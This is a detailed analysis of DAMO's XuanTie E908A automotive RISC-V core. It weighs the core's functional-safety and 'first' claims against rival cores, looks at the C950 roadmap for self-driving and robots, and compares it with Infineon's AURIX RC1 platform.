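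The percentage also depends on whether DAMO counted flipped bits, which an STL rarely catches. Suppose a core has 50 FIT of permanent faults and 50 FIT of flipped bits. If 40% of the permanent faults are harmless and the STL catches 90% of the others, it misses 3 FIT, and the SPFM for permanent faults alone is 94%.

If 15% of the flipped bits do harm, about the share in Rogenmoser and colleagues' simulations, and nothing catches them, they add 7.5 FIT. The SPFM for all the faults together is then 89.5%, just under the ASIL-B target. The failure rates are invented, but the example shows how the same core and library can score above or below 90%. A chipmaker would want both numbers and an explanation of what protects the core against flipped bits.

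### Whether the E908A is the first

The claim "first to meet both ASIL-B and ASIL-D" is false if taken literally. A core that meets ASIL-D can also be used for an ASIL-B function, and SiFive had certified ASIL-D cores by July 2024. Andes Technology (2025) announced in January 2025 that the assessor SGS TÜV had certified its D45-SE to ASIL-D. In *Nuclei Achieves Top Auto Safety*, Moyer reports that Nuclei, in China, has full ASIL-D certification for the NA900.

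DAMO's claim would also be false if it meant that no other company offers RISC-V cores at each level. SiFive's range has included separate ASIL-B and ASIL-D versions since 2022. ESWIN also has one of each. TÜV Rheinland certified ESWIN's R500A to ASIL-B in June 2025, according to ESWIN Computing (2025), and ESWIN Computing's *RISC-V Technologies* lists another core, the R520A, as certified to ASIL-D.

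The claim is most plausible if it means a chipmaker can use one design at both levels, alone for ASIL-B and in a pair for ASIL-D. SiFive and ESWIN mostly cover the two levels with different products. A chipmaker that makes both window and brake controllers would have some reason to prefer a single design, because its engineers could learn one safety manual and reuse most of their software.

SiFive may have been earlier even here. When it launched its automotive cores, it advertised "in-field configurable integrity levels" for split-lock versions such as the E6-AS. SiFive's public descriptions don't make clear whether each core of an E6-AS pair also meets ASIL-B when running separately. If each does, SiFive had a certified core of this kind more than two years before DAMO. If the cores have no safety level in that mode, DAMO could well be first.

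The SPFM claim is harder to defend, because every core with a full certificate for random faults has already reached 90%. SiFive's E6-AB, which Design & Reuse describes as using "minimal hardware redundancy", did so without a second core.

The claim is even weaker if "the industry" includes Arm. Arm's *Software Focused Range of Automotive IP* lists the Cortex-A520AE, a faster type of core, for both ASIL-B and ASIL-D applications.

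The SPFM claim can be true only if DAMO left out a condition. DAMO might mean that the E908A is the first core to pass 90% mainly through self-tests, or the first to do so without help from the rest of the chip, such as an external timer that detects when the software has stopped. Either would be an achievement, but competitors don't publish the figures needed to check either claim.

| What "first" could mean | Verdict | Reason |
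|---|---|---|
| RISC-V core good enough for both levels | false | SiFive and Andes already had ASIL-D cores |
| RISC-V supplier with a core at each level | false | SiFive had both by July 2024 |
| one RISC-V core that meets ASIL-B alone and ASIL-D in a pair | possible | depends on SiFive's E6-AS |
| any core with an SPFM above 90% | false | ASIL-D already requires 99% |
| single core above 90%, with no second core to check it | very doubtful | SiFive's E6-AB meets the ASIL-B target |
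| core above 90% mainly through self-tests, or without help from the chip | possible | no public figures to compare |

Companies in this market use "first" loosely. When ESWIN announced the R500A's certificate in June 2025, it called the core the world's first RISC-V processor with a functional safety certification. That was 11 months after SiFive's four certificates and five months after the one for Andes. DAMO's claims are probably similar, based on narrower facts whose qualifiers the marketing department left out.

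### What DAMO has published

DAMO has published very little about the E908A compared with what is public about similar cores, including DAMO's own, even allowing for the fact that news briefs have little room for technical details and companies often keep full documentation for customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

| Detail | E908A | Public information on other cores |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor and certificate | not given | SGS TÜV for Andes's D45-SE, TÜV Rheinland for ESWIN's R500A |
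| Instructions supported | RISC-V, no further details | ESWIN lists the R520A's extensions by name |
| Pipeline | not given | Nuclei's NA900 has nine stages and starts two instructions at once |
| Performance | 20% ahead of unnamed rivals | XuanTie's C910 scores 7.1 per megahertz on CoreMark |
| Clock speed | not given | XuanTie's E907 runs at up to 1 GHz |
| Area and manufacturing process | not given | XuanTie gave a 12-nanometre process for the C908's power figure |
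| Price | not given | Arm also negotiates its prices privately |
| Customers and first chip | not given | SiFive named Arkmicro as a licensee in 2024 |

Some of these gaps mean little. DAMO could only give example figures for clock speed and area, since both depend on the manufacturing process the chipmaker chooses, and hardly anyone publishes prices.

It matters more that the announcement doesn't name an assessor. Andes put its certification in the headline, and ESWIN published a picture of its certificate. A company with a finished certificate has good reason to show it, because customers look for it first. DAMO therefore probably didn't have a product certificate for the E908A on 19 October, or had one that covers less than the announcement suggests. The evidence is weak because the announcement was so short, and DAMO could disprove this conclusion by naming the assessor.

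The missing list of instructions matters particularly for domain controllers. A supplier that wants to run the door locks and the headlights on one core would need to know whether the E908A has SPMP, a RISC-V extension that restricts which parts of memory a program can reach, or something equivalent. ESWIN's R520A supports SPMP. At the summit, Krste Asanović, chief architect of RISC-V International, said SPMP had received formal approval and was especially suitable for cars because it keeps different sets of software apart.

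No chip containing the E908A has appeared in public, so carmakers have nothing to install yet, although several reports, including 钛媒体's *阿里达摩院孟建熠：玄铁芯片目前已经稳定出货超60亿颗* (2026), call the E908A itself a chip. He Ning, ESWIN's chief technology officer, told 21st Century Business Herald that even a finished chip is only the first step, because certification, the supply chain and the carmaker's own approval process take so long. ESWIN is a competitor, but it has been through this process with its own automotive microcontroller, which customers already use in displays, wireless chargers and battery management.

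### What a chipmaker would ask for

A chipmaker interested in the E908A would first want the certificate, or an expected date for it. The certificate should specify the core's exact version and configuration, and whether it covers one core, a lockstep pair or both. It would also show whether DAMO's ASIL-D claim concerns only the development process.

The chipmaker next needs the failure analysis behind the 90%, including the failure rate of each block and the share of faults that DAMO judged harmless, with reasons. It also needs to know whether DAMO measured coverage on the design code or on the netlist. By Li's figures, a library that detects 92% of faults in the design code may detect only 82% to 87% in the netlist. If 40% of faults are harmless, the core would miss the ASIL-B target at 82% coverage, with an SPFM of 89.2%, but meet it at 87% coverage, with an SPFM of 92.2%.

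DAMO has published only one of the three hardware metrics. The chipmaker also needs the latent-fault metric and the rate of undetected dangerous faults, measured in FIT (failures per billion hours), so that it can add the core's share to that of the memory, power supply and other components.

The safety manual should then list what the rest of the chip has to do. For a single core, this would include how often to run the STL, how much memory it occupies and how long it can delay an interrupt. If the manual doesn't give a maximum delay, engineers have to measure it themselves and may miss the worst case.

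For a lockstep pair, the chipmaker needs to know how many cycles separate the two cores, how to test the comparators, and which faults could affect both cores at once. If the cores share a clock and it fails, for instance, something outside the pair has to detect the failure.

SiFive says its automotive cores comply with ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for cars, but DAMO's announcement doesn't mention security. GhostWrite still had no fix six months after T-Head learned of it, so a gateway maker could also reasonably ask for a list of the E908A's known bugs and a promise about how quickly DAMO will report new ones.

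DAMO may have good answers to all of this. TechInsights considered SiFive's equivalent documents sufficient for customers to certify their own chips. Such documents matter even more for an STL-based core, because the chipmaker has to integrate the library and keep running it correctly for the life of the car.

### Six billion chips

Meng also said at the summit that companies have shipped more than 6 billion chips with XuanTie cores. This is a running total of other companies' products. According to 网易, Meng was referring to XuanTie's RISC-V cores and said the chips are used in all kinds of embedded devices, listing microcontrollers, wireless connections, display control, audio and video, and security. He didn't give a number for cars.

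Even a successful automotive business could be too small to notice in a total of 6 billion. If XuanTie's customers had sold 10 million car chips, the number Gasgoo reported for Zijing, those would make up one in every 600. The true figure could be much lower or several times higher without noticeably changing the total.

Many companies have turned XuanTie's files into working chips, so the code, manuals and compilers must be usable. The count also suggests that DAMO has enough customers to keep supporting its cores, which matters to a carmaker that will need software updates in 2040.

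It is much weaker evidence of safety. ISO 26262 lets a company use a part's good record in service to argue that it is safe, but this requires careful records of failures from essentially the same part in a comparable job, and the E908A is a new core. The owner of a wireless earphone that crashes once a month restarts it and never reports the fault, so a billion earphones would provide almost no evidence of how often the processor fails.

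### The 25% forecast

Meng also cited a forecast by Omdia, a market research company, that RISC-V will account for about 25% of all processors shipped in 2030. Reports of his speech differ on the annual growth rate behind the forecast. 钛媒体 and iFeng give almost 30%, while 网易 gives almost 50%. Over the four years from 2026 to 2030, RISC-V shipments would nearly triple at 30% and grow fivefold at 50%. If total processor shipments stayed the same, RISC-V would need a share of about 9% today to reach 25% at the slower rate, but only about 5% at the faster one.

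Meng's 25% forecast is close to another from the summit. Andrea Gallo, the chief executive of RISC-V International, said that RISC-V's share across the main markets would rise from 2.5% in 2021 to 33.7% in 2031, according to 21st Century Business Herald. At a constant annual growth rate, the share would reach 26% in 2030. Gallo's job is to promote RISC-V, and the two forecasts may not count the same things, but their similarity suggests that Meng's wasn't unusually optimistic.

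Neither forecast is much help in judging the E908A's prospects. Omdia measures share by number of processors, so a cheap controller in a light bulb counts as much as one in a car's brakes. RISC-V could reach 25% through household devices alone, even if carmakers stayed with Arm and Infineon's older chips. A single named customer for the E908A, with a date for its first chip, would be better evidence of demand in cars.

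## The roadmap to the end of 2027: the C950A for self-driving and robots

A core like the E908A can supervise a self-driving computer, but it is too small to run the driving software. DAMO plans faster automotive cores for that job, starting with the C925A and C930A and ending with the C950A, 网易 reports. DAMO already offers server cores called the C925, C930 and C950. The automotive cores are almost certainly versions of these, just as the E908A is a version of the E908, although DAMO hasn't said so outright. It has published no specifications for the C950A, so the C950 is the best guide to it.

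### The C950

DAMO launched the C950 in Shanghai on 24 March 2026. The core decodes eight instructions per clock cycle, compared with three for the XuanTie 910 of 2019. It has a 16-stage pipeline, a top speed of 3.2 GHz and can keep more than 1,000 instructions in progress, as 李 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site 环球网. At 3.2 GHz, it could in theory decode 25.6 billion instructions a second. Real programs run far fewer because many instructions must wait for the result of an earlier one.

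Room for 1,000 instructions helps the core keep working while it waits for memory. Fetching a value from main memory takes roughly 100 billionths of a second, or 320 cycles at 3.2 GHz. If the core gets through three other instructions per cycle in the meantime, it needs space for about 960 of them. The 910 has space for 192, so at the same rate it would fill up after 64 cycles and have to wait. The C950's longer pipeline divides the work into smaller steps, which allows a faster clock, but a wrong guess about a branch usually wastes more cycles.

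The C950 scores more than 22 points per gigahertz on SPECint2006, or about 70 at full speed, according to CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950*. The score is how many times faster a processor is than a 1997 Sun workstation, averaged over 12 programs. The 910 scored 6.11 per gigahertz, so XuanTie's fastest core now does about 3.6 times as much work per cycle as its fastest did seven years ago. SPEC, the organisation behind the benchmark, retired it in 2018, so it is more useful for comparing XuanTie cores with each other than with the latest from Arm or Intel.

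There is little independent evidence of the C950's performance so far. Nick Brown, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh who was among the first to try the C950, told the Shanghai conference that it was the first RISC-V processor to rival mainstream server products. *Performance Evaluation of Fast Fourier Transforms on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) tested an earlier XuanTie core, the C920v2, in a server chip. On average, it reached about 15% of the speed of a core in a current AMD laptop processor. Car radar uses Fourier transforms to work out the distance and speed of other vehicles. CNX Software says the C950 is three times as fast as the C920. If that held for Fourier transforms too, the C950 would still run them at less than half the speed of the AMD core.

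### A language model without a GPU

In August 2026 DAMO announced that the C950 had run Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba language model with 27 billion parameters, without a graphics processor. The model produced 30 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, the first within 1.9 seconds. 钟 (2026), in *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU*, reports these figures as measurements and describes the C950 as a 64-core chip that TSMC makes on a 5-nanometre process.

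It isn't certain that DAMO has such a chip. In March Alibaba said only that it had verified the C950 on a 5-nanometre process, and it didn't name the manufacturer, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026). "Verified" could refer to a small test chip or to simulations of the finished layout. Brown's trial suggests that some working hardware existed by then, but it may have had only a few cores. DAMO may therefore have measured a smaller system and calculated the speed of the 64-core version from it. Meng expects the first servers with the C950 in 2027, so until DAMO describes the machine, the 30 tokens per second are best treated as a figure for an unreleased server.

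The speed is plausible. To produce one token, the processor normally has to read all 27 billion parameters from memory. At four bits each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes, so 30 tokens per second requires about 405 gigabytes per second, roughly what eight channels of fast server memory provide. AMD reports up to 24.5 tokens per second for the same model on its Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a PC processor whose memory supplies 256 gigabytes per second. That bandwidth would normally limit the AMD chip to about 19 tokens per second, but the model exceeds this by drafting several tokens at a time and checking them together. DAMO may have used the same method.

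A car would not get the same result from the same cores. Nvidia's Thor, a current chip for self-driving cars, has about 273 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which all the programs in the car's main computer share. Without the shortcut, that would allow at most 20 tokens per second even if nothing else were running. The 1.9-second delay before the first token is a bigger problem, because a car at 120 km/h travels 63 metres in that time. A model of this size might help the car understand a police officer's hand signals at a closed junction, but another program has to do the emergency braking.

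### Turning a server core into an automotive one

Arm has already adapted a server core for cars, as DAMO is attempting to do. Its Neoverse V3AE, which Nvidia uses in Thor, is an automotive version of the Neoverse V3. "AE" stands for "Automotive Enhanced", the English equivalent of the term DAMO uses for the E908A. A server core can therefore be a reasonable starting point, although Arm had years of experience with smaller automotive cores first.

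The hardest part is probably detecting faults. Lockstep needs a second copy of the core, and the C950 is a very large core. The two copies also have to behave identically in every cycle unless one is faulty. A branch predictor contains thousands of entries, which hold random values when the power comes on. If the two cores start with different values, they predict branches differently, fetch different instructions and trigger a fault report even though neither is faulty. Designers have to give every such table a known starting state, and a server core has many of them.

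Using self-test programs instead would be just as difficult. Li Weili named predictors and prefetchers as hard to test even in microcontrollers, and a core like the C950 depends on both for much of its speed. Small checker cores might be a good compromise, but *PEEK* tested them in simulation, and DAMO would have to get them through certification. The C950 does have a standard interface for recording hardware errors, such as a flipped bit found by a cache, but some other circuit has to detect the error first.

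Temperature is a problem for both DAMO and the chipmaker. Servers run in cooled rooms, but a chip for a car's main computer typically has to work from −40 °C to 85 or 105 °C to pass AEC-Q100, a set of tests carmakers usually require. Transistors leak more current when they are hot, and the leakage heats them further, so a chipmaker that has to guarantee operation in a parked car on a summer day will often choose a lower clock speed. DAMO can design for these temperatures, but AEC-Q100 applies to finished chips, so its customers' chips have to pass the tests.

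Server designers care most about average speed, but a braking program has to finish on time every time. Suppose it reads 20,000 values and needs each one to find the next. If the values are in a cache that takes 20 billionths of a second per read, reading them all takes 0.4 milliseconds. If a navigation program has just filled the cache with map data, the values have to come from main memory, which takes 2 milliseconds. The braking program may then miss its deadline even though nothing has failed.

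The C950 already has a partial remedy, because cloud companies have a similar problem with customers who share a server. CNX Software lists two RISC-V extensions that let the operating system label each program's memory requests and limit how much of the cache and memory bandwidth it can use. A carmaker could reserve 6 of the 8 megabytes in the largest shared cache for driving. This makes delays shorter and easier to predict, but engineers still have to find the longest possible delay. They will probably have to add a generous margin to whatever they measure, because the core reorders a thousand instructions.

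Finally, the driving software must be protected from other software on the chip. The C950 supports hypervisors, programs that divide one computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system, so entertainment could run in one and driving in another. The C950 also supports an extension that checks which parts of physical memory each group of programs may use, which adds a second barrier behind the usual address translation. Such barriers work only if every instruction goes through them, as the GhostWrite flaw in the C910 showed.

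DAMO has begun to gather some of what it needs for this work. 李 reports that partners are developing compilers for functional safety, and that the certification company SGS has joined a DAMO-led industry alliance to work on testing and certification. The schedule is still tight, because the end of 2027 is only 21 months after the C950's launch and Li estimated that certification would take three to five years. Either DAMO began the safety work long before it launched the C950, or "launch" means that customers will receive the design before the certificate is ready. If the first products follow the C950A's release by four years, as they did with the C910, they would reach buyers at the end of 2031.

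### What remains after a slower clock and paired cores

The C950's benchmark score is for a core running at full speed with nothing checking it. In a car, the core is likely to run slower and be checked. The older C910 gives an idea of how much slower. T-Head advertised 2.5 GHz for it on a 12-nanometre process, but Chips and Cheese's *A RISC-V Progress Check* (2025) shows that it runs at 1.85 GHz in the TH1520, a chip that TSMC makes on such a process. That is 26% less, even though the TH1520 isn't a car chip. The same reduction would bring the C950 from 3.2 GHz to about 2.4 GHz.

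The table applies this to a cluster of eight cores, the largest the C950 allows. Each core scores 22 points per gigahertz, and a lockstep pair counts as one core.

| Eight cores used as | Clock | Cores doing separate work | Combined score | Share of the server figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| server, no pairs | 3.2 GHz | 8 | 563 | 100% |
| car, no pairs | 2.4 GHz | 8 | 422 | 75% |
| car, one pair | 2.4 GHz | 7 | 370 | 66% |
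| car, four pairs | 2.4 GHz | 4 | 211 | 38% |

The totals are somewhat too high because adding up the scores ignores the competition between cores for memory. But memory doesn't slow down with the cores, so the loss from the lower clock should be slightly smaller than 25%. The bottom row is also pessimistic, because a chipmaker could pair cores only for steering and braking if the C950A can switch between paired and unpaired modes.

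### Five times what?

DAMO is aiming for the C950A to deliver five times the performance of existing automotive RISC-V products, according to 钛媒体 and TechNode. DAMO did not name the products or the benchmark. 网易 gives a different baseline, "the first-generation product", which might be DAMO's own C925A or the E908A.

Most automotive RISC-V chips on the road are microcontrollers, and the target is easy to meet if they are the comparison. They have far too little memory to run SPECint2006, but they can run CoreMark, a much smaller test. A microcontroller that runs at 200 MHz and scores a typical 3 points per megahertz reaches 600 points. The C910 in the TH1520 reaches about 13,000, roughly 22 times as many. If DAMO meant a lighting chip such as Zijing's M100, the C910, which dates from 2019, would already have met the target several times over.

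The claim is more interesting if the baseline is faster. The cores below have plausible speeds for an automotive core that can run Linux, though no car is known to use them as its main processor. The clock speeds for the C925 and C930 are assumptions. The last column shows the clock speed a single C950 core would need to be five times as fast as each baseline.

| Baseline | SPECint2006 score | Five times that | Clock needed for one C950 core |
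|---|---|---|---|
| C910 at 1.85 GHz | 11 | 57 | 2.6 GHz |
| C910 at 2.5 GHz | 15 | 76 | 3.5 GHz |
| C925 at 2 GHz | 24 | 120 | 5.5 GHz |
| C930 at 2 GHz | 34 | 170 | 7.7 GHz |

If the baseline is a core like the C910, a fivefold gain is ambitious but believable. DAMO would get about that much by putting the C950 into a car at a slightly lower clock speed. If the baseline is the C925 or C930, a single core can't deliver a fivefold gain, because it would have to run at about 5.5 GHz, and no processor design of this kind comes close to that in a hot car.

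DAMO could still reach the target by comparing whole chips. Four C925A cores at 2 GHz would have a combined score of 96, and eight C950A cores at 2.7 GHz would score 475, about five times as much. If all eight had to run in pairs, the ratio would fall to about two and a half. DAMO could also include AI work in the comparison. The C950 can be connected to XuanTie's matrix accelerator, which multiplies grids of numbers, and adding one could easily make a neural network run ten times faster without speeding up ordinary software.

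The target is probably for a single core compared with something like the C910, since this interpretation needs no extra assumptions and gives about the right number. That is a guess, which DAMO could settle by naming the baseline. A carmaker would also want to know whether the target applies before or after lockstep.

### What the CPU does in a self-driving computer

After a camera takes a picture of the road, a dedicated circuit corrects its brightness and colour. A neural accelerator then runs the networks that find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. The CPU starts each of these steps and matches the picture with radar readings from the same moment. It also runs the ordinary programs in the driving software, such as a check that the planned path doesn't need more grip than a wet road provides. Then it sends the result to the steering and brakes.

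The C950A would do the CPU's share of this work. Makers of driving chips mostly advertise the speed of the accelerator, measured in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). An accelerator with a 128 by 128 grid of multipliers has 16,384 of them, each performing one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so at 1 GHz the total is about 33 TOPS. This figure assumes that every multiplier is busy in every cycle, usually with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

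This works for neural networks because they repeat the same simple calculation billions of times. Ordinary software is full of decisions, such as what to do if the radar detects an object that the camera doesn't. The next instruction depends on the outcome of each decision, which 16,384 multipliers don't help determine. You can therefore tell almost nothing about a CPU core from a TOPS figure, and little about an accelerator from a SPECint2006 score.

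How much a faster CPU helps depends on how long the rest of the system waits for it. If the accelerator needs 30 milliseconds per picture and the CPU another 10, the car reacts after 40. A CPU five times as fast cuts this to 32 milliseconds, while doubling the accelerator's speed instead cuts it to 25. The CPU may matter even less in newer systems, where one large network turns camera pictures directly into a planned path and replaces much of the ordinary software.

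But Gasgoo's *In the Era of Large Models, Is It Time for Chips to Change Strategy?* (2026) points out that AI models change by the month, while carmakers take years to develop a car and owners keep it for even longer. Accelerators are inflexible, so one from 2028 may not support a calculation used in a neural network from 2032. The CPU can run that calculation, though slowly, and a fast CPU with good vector instructions may be just quick enough to keep an old car up to date.

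The current competition is mostly Arm. The table lists three well-known chips, with each company's own accelerator figure for 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | CPU cores | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving chip of 2019 | 12 Arm Cortex-A72 | 74 TOPS |
| Nvidia Orin | 12 Arm Cortex-A78AE | 254 TOPS |
| Nvidia Thor | 14 Arm Neoverse V3AE | 1,000 TOPS |

From the first chip to the last, the accelerator figure rose more than thirteenfold, while the number of CPU cores rose from 12 to 14. The cores also improved a great deal, since the V3AE comes from a server design and the A72 was a phone core. Chipmakers evidently still think a fast CPU is worth paying for, which is encouraging for DAMO. It also means the C950A will have to compete with the V3AE, which was already in production cars in 2025.

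Chinese chips mostly use Arm too, including Horizon's Journey 6 and Black Sesame's C1296. A company that designs its own driving chip could swap in the C950A and keep its accelerator. The C950 conforms to RVA23, so Linux and much other standard software should run without changes, but the company would have to port its own driving software to RISC-V and retest it. Li seems to recognise that RISC-V still has a long way to go in self-driving. Gasgoo reported that in September he called on more companies to develop high-performance cores for it, even though they would be competitors.

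### Robots think slowly and move quickly

Embodied AI, the other half of DAMO's roadmap, means AI that controls a physical body such as a robot's. A humanoid robot has to run some control tasks much faster than others. In Helix, a system the American robot company Figure described in 2025, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network turns its output into movements 200 times a second. At the lowest level, motor controllers adjust the current in each joint, typically 10,000 to 20,000 times a second.

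One processor can't easily do all of this well. If a robot with its weight concentrated one metre above its feet leans by one degree and does nothing to correct it, it will be leaning by about 20 degrees after 1.2 seconds. A C950 running Qwen3.8-27B would not have produced its first token by then. That delay is acceptable when the robot is deciding which cupboard to open, as long as something else keeps it upright.

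| Task | Typical rate | XuanTie core that might suit it |
|---|---|---|
| understanding the scene, planning | a few times a second | C950A, with an accelerator |
| coordinating the whole body | 200 to 1,000 times a second | C925A or C930A |
| controlling the current in one motor | 10,000 to 20,000 times a second | E907 or E908A |

XuanTie can already serve the bottom row, since motor control is one of the E907's intended uses. A humanoid may have 30 or more joints, each with its own motor controller, so one robot could use dozens of these cores but only one or two chips with a C950A. The E908A would make most sense in joints strong enough to hurt someone, where a controller has to detect its own faults.

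ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, so a robot maker has to follow other standards. ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots and ISO 13482 to personal care robots, such as one that helps an old person out of bed. For the electronics, manufacturers generally rely on ISO 13849 or on IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262. ISO 13849 grades safety functions from a to e, while IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

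Much of the evidence for a car core can be reused, but the grades don't convert automatically. IEC 61508 uses the safe failure fraction, which resembles the single-point fault metric (SPFM). For a complex part without a backup, such as a single processor core, a fraction of 90% allows SIL 2 and 99% allows SIL 3. The E908A's SPFM of "above 90%" doesn't by itself show that it meets the SIL 2 threshold, because the SPFM counts faults with no effect as safe, while the current edition of IEC 61508 leaves them out of the calculation.

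The core in the earlier example has an SPFM of 91% and catches 51 of its 60 FIT of dangerous faults. If all its harmless faults have no effect, its safe failure fraction is 85%, which limits it to SIL 1. A robot maker would need DAMO's full failure analysis to find out whether the E908A has the same limit.

An industrial arm can usually reach a safe state by cutting power to its motors and applying the brakes, but a humanoid robot that does this falls over, possibly onto someone. It has to keep balancing after a fault, much as a self-driving car has to keep steering until it can pull over. A lockstep pair that only detects errors isn't enough, so the robot needs a second computer that can take over, or at least a simpler controller that can lower it to the floor. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

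DAMO's roadmap contains very little that is specific to robots. It names no robot company, robot safety standard or core designed specifically for joints or balance. 钛媒体 describes the planned products as high-performance automotive processors for self-driving and embodied AI, so robots appear to be a second market for the same cores. DAMO had already listed "high-end robotics" among the uses for the original C950 in March, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba's DAMO Academy Unveils New CPU With Native Support for Large Model* (2026).

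Selling one core to both markets is reasonable. Cars and robots both need to process camera images on limited power and keep critical software separate from the rest. Nvidia already sells versions of Thor for each. But a robot maker can't use the C950A until a chipmaker combines it with an accelerator, fast memory and connections to the motors, and so far no company has announced such a chip.

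## After the launch: Infineon's RISC-V platform, carmakers' schedules and trade rules

Sixteen days after DAMO launched the E908A, Infineon announced a RISC-V platform for many of the same jobs. The German company leads the automotive microcontroller market with almost 29%, according to heise online's *RISC-V for cars*. Its AURIX chips already control brakes, steering and engines. DAMO's customers will therefore compete with a RISC-V chip from a supplier that carmakers know well.

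### The AURIX RC1

In March 2025, Infineon (2025) promised a family of RISC-V chips, to be sold alongside its chips that use Arm's instruction set or Infineon's own, TriCore. It announced the family's first platform, the AURIX RC1, on 4 November 2026 and launched it in China at an event in Shanghai on 19 November. More than a hundred guests attended, including people from most of China's large carmakers, according to 电子产品世界's *英飞凌AURIX RC1产品现场发布暨RISC-V Club成立仪式成功举办* (2026).

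Infineon's Zhong Xiaolong said in Shanghai that the RC1 would cover body functions, battery management, braking, steering and the powertrain. It would also suit zone controllers and the safety monitoring of driver-assistance and cockpit computers, according to Gasgoo's *RISC-V enters vehicles, automakers begin drawing up timelines* (2026). These uses include nearly everything the press has listed for the E908A. Liu adds motion controllers for robots, the part of DAMO's robot market that a small core can serve.

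The RC1 chip is not yet on sale. Infineon plans to supply samples in the first half of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *英飞凌计划推出首款采用开放标准指令集架构RISC-V的MCU平台* (2026). TrendForce had expected samples in 2026 and mass production in 2028 or 2029, in *Infineon Reportedly Set to Build RISC-V Auto MCUs at TSMC Dresden Fab* (2025). The samples are behind that schedule, so production may be late too.

In the meantime, customers can use a virtual prototype, a program that imitates the chip on an ordinary computer. It runs the same machine code as the real chip, and its simulated ports and timers respond as the real ones would. A supplier can load its braking software, simulate a broken wheel-speed sensor and see whether the software reacts correctly. Such models usually sacrifice exact timing for speed, so the supplier still needs a real chip to show that the software always meets its deadlines. Synopsys, which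 built the prototype with Infineon and sells the tool, says customers can complete up to 90% of software validation before they have the hardware, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Virtual Development of Next-Generation Automotive and Physical AI Applications*. The remaining 10% may well be the hardest to complete.

Infineon offers free trials of the software for up to six months. It also sells DRIVECORE, a range of software bundles with drivers and other basic programs. Infineon (2026) added a bundle for its RISC-V prototype in March. Neusoft Reach, a Chinese software company, has already used the virtual prototype to adapt NeuSAR, its version of the AUTOSAR software. It plans to release a development kit when the samples come out in 2027.

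### What four carmakers said

Chery gave the firmest commitment in Shanghai. Its executive vice-president, Qi Shilong, said the company would be among the first to mass-produce cars with the RC1, though he named no model. He offered to test the RC1 in body, heating and cooling, and powertrain functions, and to share data from Chery's production of more than two million cars a year. The dates he gave, 2027, 2029 and 2030, are for joint work with Infineon on interface specifications, development tools and certification.

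Qi wants changing a chip to be more like changing a setting. Chery now has to redo the low-level software each time it changes chips, but with common interfaces it could adapt that software once and use it on several chips. He also asked for at least two or three suppliers at every important step, so that carmakers don't replace one dependence with another, according to *RISC-V上车，车企开始排时间表* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina.

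Leapmotor's head of supply chain, Shu Chuncheng, said RISC-V products would appear "very soon" in its new generation of cars, but didn't say whose chips it would use. The company's microcontrollers still mostly use Arm or proprietary instruction sets. Leapmotor has nearly halved the number of control units in its cars over six generations of electronics, and each redesign gives it a chance to choose new chips.

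Geely gave no schedule. Wei Hao, who had proposed comparing costs and performance, also wanted to know how a chip detects faults, what evidence the supplier can provide, and who will be accountable when something goes wrong years later. He said that even with an open architecture, a specific company and team must take responsibility for each product.

Xiaomi is still doing research with Infineon on faster communication hardware, AI on small chips and the separation of programs that share a chip. Its open-source operating system, openvela, supports RISC-V, and manufacturers have put openvela in more than ten million household and other connected devices. Xiaomi has developed three generations of zone controllers with partners and is working on a fourth, but it hasn't said that the fourth will use the RC1.

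Carmakers have therefore moved beyond general interest in RISC-V, but only Chery has publicly committed to Infineon's platform. None of the four has named a car and a date, which is understandable because the chip doesn't exist yet. Zhang Yongwei, whose China EV100 research institute organised the event with Infineon, thought RISC-V chips might reach cars in large numbers within a year or two in some areas. Given Infineon's schedule, most of those chips will come from other companies.

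### A finished chip and a licensed design

Infineon and DAMO sell to different customers. A parts supplier can put an RC1 on a circuit board, but it cannot use the E908A until a chipmaker builds a chip around it.

| | AURIX RC1 | XuanTie E908A |
|---|---|---|
| Product | complete microcontroller | design files for a processor core |
| Direct customer | parts supplier or carmaker | chipmaker |
| First chip | samples due in the first half of 2027 | none announced |
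| Company responsible for the chip's safety evidence | Infineon | the chipmaker, with DAMO's evidence for the core |
| Software before the chip arrives | virtual prototype, drivers, NeuSAR | nothing announced |
| Named carmaker | Chery | none |
| Use inside another company's large chip | no | yes |

The difference would matter most after a failure. Suppose a steering controller resets itself once a month in a few hundred cars. If it contains an RC1, the supplier sends the chip and the fault records to Infineon, whose engineers know the core, the surrounding circuits and the drivers. If it contains an E908A, the chipmaker first has to find out whether the fault is in DAMO's core or in its own circuits. DAMO can correct the core's design, but only the chipmaker can make new chips or change the drivers. Good contracts can settle who does what, but a carmaker that asks Wei's questions will still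 find it easier to deal with one experienced company.

DAMO and Arteris have tested three XuanTie cores, the C908, C920 and C930, with Arteris's on-chip connections (Arteris, 2025). A chipmaker that uses one of these combinations can skip some of the integration work. The E908A came out a year later and would need similar testing, along with the safety evidence.

Licensing a design also lets a chipmaker choose the memory and connections, which a finished chip doesn't allow, and may lead to a cheaper chip for a particular job. A company that designs driver-assistance chips can build the E908A into one as a safety island. Infineon's RC1 can't be used that way, but a carmaker could place one next to the main driver-assistance chip to do much the same monitoring. Several self-driving computers already use an older AURIX like this. The separate chip costs more and takes up board space, but a fault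 in the main chip's power supply is less likely to disable it.

### How the RC1 could help or hurt XuanTie

Cai Jingyang of Luxshare, a parts supplier, said RISC-V has been slow to spread in cars because companies wait for good tools before they choose a chip. Toolmakers, in turn, wait for software and other support to develop, which depends on more chips being used in cars. Infineon is large enough to break this cycle, and DAMO's customers could also use a RISC-V compiler that a toolmaker certifies for Infineon's customers.

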